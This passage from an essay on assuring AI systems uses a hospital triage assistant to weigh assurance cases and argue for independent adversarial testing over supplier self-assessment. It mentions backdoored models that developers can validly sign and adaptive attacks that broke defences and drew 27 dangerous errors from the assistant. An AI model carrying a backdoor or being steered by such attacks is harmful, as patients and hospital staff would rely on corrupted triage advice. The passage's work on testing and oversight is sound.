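Setting out the case like this makes it easy to see that the second and fifth claims are the weakest. Nobody has tested the second, and the evidence for the fifth hardly supports it, since a developer can validly sign a backdoored model. The hospital could test the second claim by showing nurses planted errors in an exercise. It probably can't do much about the fifth, so it should narrow that claim by stating that the case assumes an honest and competent developer.

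The hospital can also use the third column to decide when to reassess. If the supplier updates the booking software, staff can see which claim is no longer supported and don't have to repeat the entire assessment.

An assurance case starts from the conclusion its author wants, so a supplier may collect supporting evidence and never look for evidence against it. A neat diagram can also make weak evidence look strong. The more claims an argument depends on, the less certain its conclusion becomes. If five necessary claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. These are good reasons to have someone else try to find flaws in the argument, but not to prefer a simple pass mark, which depends on the same assumptions without listing them.

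### Who should do the assessment

Suppliers have a strong case for assessing their own systems because they have the code, the weights and the engineers, and can test every version before release. But they gain from a good result, and they may miss the same weaknesses as the people who designed the defence.

The findings of Nasr and colleagues support outside testing, because defences that had looked almost perfect in their designers' tests failed when other people attacked them. Weaker attacks and smaller budgets could explain the difference without any dishonesty by the designers. Several of the outside researchers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the independence that mattered was from the defences' designers, not necessarily from the industry.

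ETSI requires testing but only recommends independent testers. Poretschkin and colleagues allow an expert to judge the developer's documents, but say that an assessor's own tests give more assurance. The cheaper document review may be enough for the offline crop classifier. For the triage assistant, it could easily have missed the 27 dangerous errors, because the supplier would have had no reason to write that attack.

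Outside testers have weaknesses too. A tester chosen and paid by the supplier may hope for more work, and one without access to the system prompt and filters can't design a proper adaptive attack. Wider access would help, but Poretschkin and colleagues warn that more transparency can also help attackers. Government testers make mistakes too, such as the router error in AISI's simulated network, which AISI disclosed and plans to correct.

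The hospital has the least technical skill of the three, but it knows things the others don't, for example how many patients arrive on a bad night and whether nurses form their own view first. It will also have to treat those patients if the assistant fails. A sensible division of work would have the supplier provide access and its own test results, independent testers choose the attacks, and the hospital set the limits before it sees any results. The hospital should pay the testers itself, or share the cost with other hospitals that use the same product, so that the supplier can't replace a tester for finding too many problems.
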